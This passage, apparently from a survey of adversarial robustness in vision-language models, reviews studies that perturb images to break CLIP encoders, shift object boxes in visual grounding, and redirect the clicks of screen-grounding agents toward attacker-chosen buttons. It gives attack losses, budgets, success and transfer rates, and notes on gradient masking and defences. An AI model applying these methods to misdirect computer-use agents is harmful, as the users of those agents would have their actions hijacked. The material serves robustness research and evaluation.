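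The heads that contributed most to robustness attended most to blank white regions. A few heads slightly reduced robustness, and their attention was more spread out and followed the objects more closely, as in ordinary CLIP. Nie and colleagues call this causal evidence that attending to blank regions instead of texture makes the encoder robust. The measurement compares accuracy with and without the heads, so it supports the claim that they affect robustness, but it cannot show that they help because of where they attend.

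Shapley values can also hide redundancy. If either head in the example gave 60% accuracy on its own, each would have a value of 20, although switching off only one would not lower accuracy. The values depend on what replaces an inactive head's output. These values also come from only one layer of one model on one dataset.

Nie and colleagues tested the role of attention more directly by replacing most of the output of CLIP's first attention layer with the same pattern for every image, leaving the model's weights unchanged. On Caltech256, this raised accuracy under attack from 0% to 44.2%. Blurring the image slightly before it entered CLIP alone raised accuracy to 57.5%, and doing both raised it to 82.5%.

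These figures are probably too high. A blur is differentiable, so an attack that took it into account should have defeated ordinary CLIP much more often. FARE's accuracy under Carlini and Wagner's attack, averaged over 16 datasets, fell only from 54.6% to 54.5% as the perturbation budget grew from 1/255 to 4/255. That can be a sign of gradient masking, though a poorly tuned attack could have the same effect. The results suggest that the first layers matter a great deal, but a stronger attack might expose weaknesses that FARE's later layers help to repair.

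### Boxes written as text

Some vision-language models return a box around an object the user describes, a task called visual grounding. They write the coordinates of the box's corners in their answer. An attacker can change the box with the same kind of loss that changes a caption, but these models have no separate box regression or duplicate removal to attack.

In *Adversarial Robustness for Visual Grounding of Multimodal Large Language Models*, Gao, Bai and colleagues (2024) attacked MiniGPT-v2 using 100 steps of projected gradient descent (PGD) with a perturbation limit of 16/255. They counted a box as correct if its overlap with the true one exceeded 0.5. Without an attack, accuracy averaged about 81% over eight test sets. Attacking only the image encoder reduced it to 23.2%, while lowering the probability of the correct box text reduced it to 33.9%.

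The targeted attacks worked less often. Attacks meant to make the model place the described object in the top-left corner of the image succeeded 61.8% of the time. Attacks meant to swap the boxes of different objects in the same picture, so that a request for one returned the box of another, succeeded 30.1% of the time. Even without an attack, the model returned the swapped box in 8.9% of cases.

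An attacker can also mislead a model about objects' positions by adding another object to the image. *Dynamic Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Multimodal Large Language Models* (Bao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model correctly judges where a phone is relative to a bottle, but gets it wrong once a canister is added nearby. The researchers trained an image-editing model to find such edits and a vision-language model to withstand them, in alternating rounds. The editing model earned no reward if it noticeably changed the objects in the question, so it had to change their surroundings, much as Saha and colleagues' corner patch did. Bao and colleagues report that the training made the vision-language model more robust and less likely to describe things that were not there.

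### Where to click

Software agents that operate a computer use a similar ability. Given a screenshot and an instruction such as "open the settings", a screen-grounding model returns the place to click. If the position is wrong, the agent can press the wrong button.

Zhao, Chen and Wang (2025), in *On the Robustness of GUI Grounding Models Against Image Attacks*, attacked the encoders of three such models with a perturbation budget of 16/255. On high-resolution screenshots, OS-Atlas, which returns a box and clicks its centre, lost 59.0% of its original success rate, and UGround, which returns a single point, lost 41.3%. Ordinary noise and blur did much less harm, lowering success by at most 5.3 percentage points. Shrinking the screenshots raised UGround's loss under attack to 70.9%. The third model, SeeClick, tested only on small screenshots, lost 72.7%.

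A fall in the success rate can understate how many clicks changed. If an alteration spoils 20 clicks out of 100 and corrects 18 others, the success rate falls by only two points. *GUI-Perturbed* (2026), a test of screen-grounding models on altered screenshots, therefore reports the share of outcomes that flip as well as the net drop. The distinction hardly matters for the encoder attack. *MissClick* (Ran and Zhao, 2026) repeated that attack on OS-Atlas and UGround, counting only tasks each model had originally done correctly, and got success rates of 58.5% and 42.2%.

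Ran and Zhao then improved the attack on the text. OS-Atlas and UGround write each coordinate as digits on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Changing 412 to 712 moves the click by almost a third of the screen, while changing it to 417 probably leaves it on the same button. A loss that only lowers the probability of the correct text treats both changes as progress. Ran and Zhao instead computed an expected coordinate from the digit probabilities,

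$$\tilde c=\sum_{j=1}^{m}10^{\,m-j}\sum_{v=0}^{9}v\,p_j(v),$$

where $m$ is the number of digits and $p_j(v)$ is the probability that digit $j$ is $v$. The untargeted attack pushes the expected click as far as possible from the right place.

This works poorly for a targeted attack. If the model gives 1 and 9 equal probability as the first digit, the expected digit is 5, but the model will not write a 5. For targeted attacks, Ran and Zhao therefore raised the probability of each target digit directly, giving the hundreds digit ten times the weight of the tens digit and a hundred times the weight of the ones digit. The table gives success rates in percent at 16/255.

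| What the attack aims at | OS-Atlas, any wrong click | UGround, any wrong click | OS-Atlas, chosen target | UGround, chosen target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder features | 58.5 | 42.2 | – | – |
| Whole text of the answer | 37.9 | 27.1 | 13.1 | 15.6 |
| Expected click position | 75.1 | 72.9 | 15.7 | 27.6 |
| Digits, equal weights | 43.9 | 27.0 | 35.2 | 50.7 |
| Digits, weighted by place | 62.7 | 53.9 | 44.9 | 62.7 |

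Gao and colleagues suggested that attacking the text works less well than attacking the encoder because it mainly disturbs the writing of the answer, while the task depends on the image. The table points to a simpler reason, at least for clicks, which is that the text loss doesn't measure how far the click moves. When the loss does measure this, attacking the output works better than attacking the encoder.

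The choice of target also affects the results. Zhao and colleagues tried to force clicks into a corner region covering 0.04% of the screen, and succeeded 0.4% of the time on OS-Atlas and 9.9% on UGround. Ran and Zhao aimed at other real buttons and fields, whose median size was 0.8% of the screen. In both papers, forcing a click on a chosen target was harder with OS-Atlas than with UGround, and Zhao and colleagues suggest that a box is a harder target than a point. But causing an arbitrary wrong click was no harder with OS-Atlas, so returning a box did not make it more robust in general.

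With a smaller perturbation limit of 4/255, Ran and Zhao still caused a wrong click in about 54% of tasks on both models, and a click on the chosen target in 25% of tasks on OS-Atlas and 35% on UGround. OpenFlamingo's captions were already almost worthless at 1/255, but this doesn't show that pointing is harder to attack than describing, because the models have different encoders and the tasks are scored differently. A click counts as right anywhere on the button, while each wrong word can lower a caption's score. A fair test would ask one model to describe and locate the same objects, and record the smallest perturbation that spoils each answer.

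The attacks on clicks were much weaker without access to the target model. Images made for OS-Atlas caused a wrong click on UGround 17.0% of the time, and images made for UGround caused one on OS-Atlas 38.6% of the time. The encoder attack transferred better from UGround to OS-Atlas, succeeding 54.7% of the time, almost as often as attacking OS-Atlas's encoder directly. Both models derive from Qwen2-VL, so similar encoders may explain this, but the encoder attack transferred from OS-Atlas to UGround only 14.2% of the time.

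Compressing or blurring the altered screenshots reduced wrong clicks to between 13% and 21%, and clicks on the attacker's chosen target to below 5%. It also lowered accuracy on clean screenshots by up to five points. Ran and Zhao had not designed the altered images to withstand either step, and an attacker who expected a fixed blur could include it when computing the gradient.
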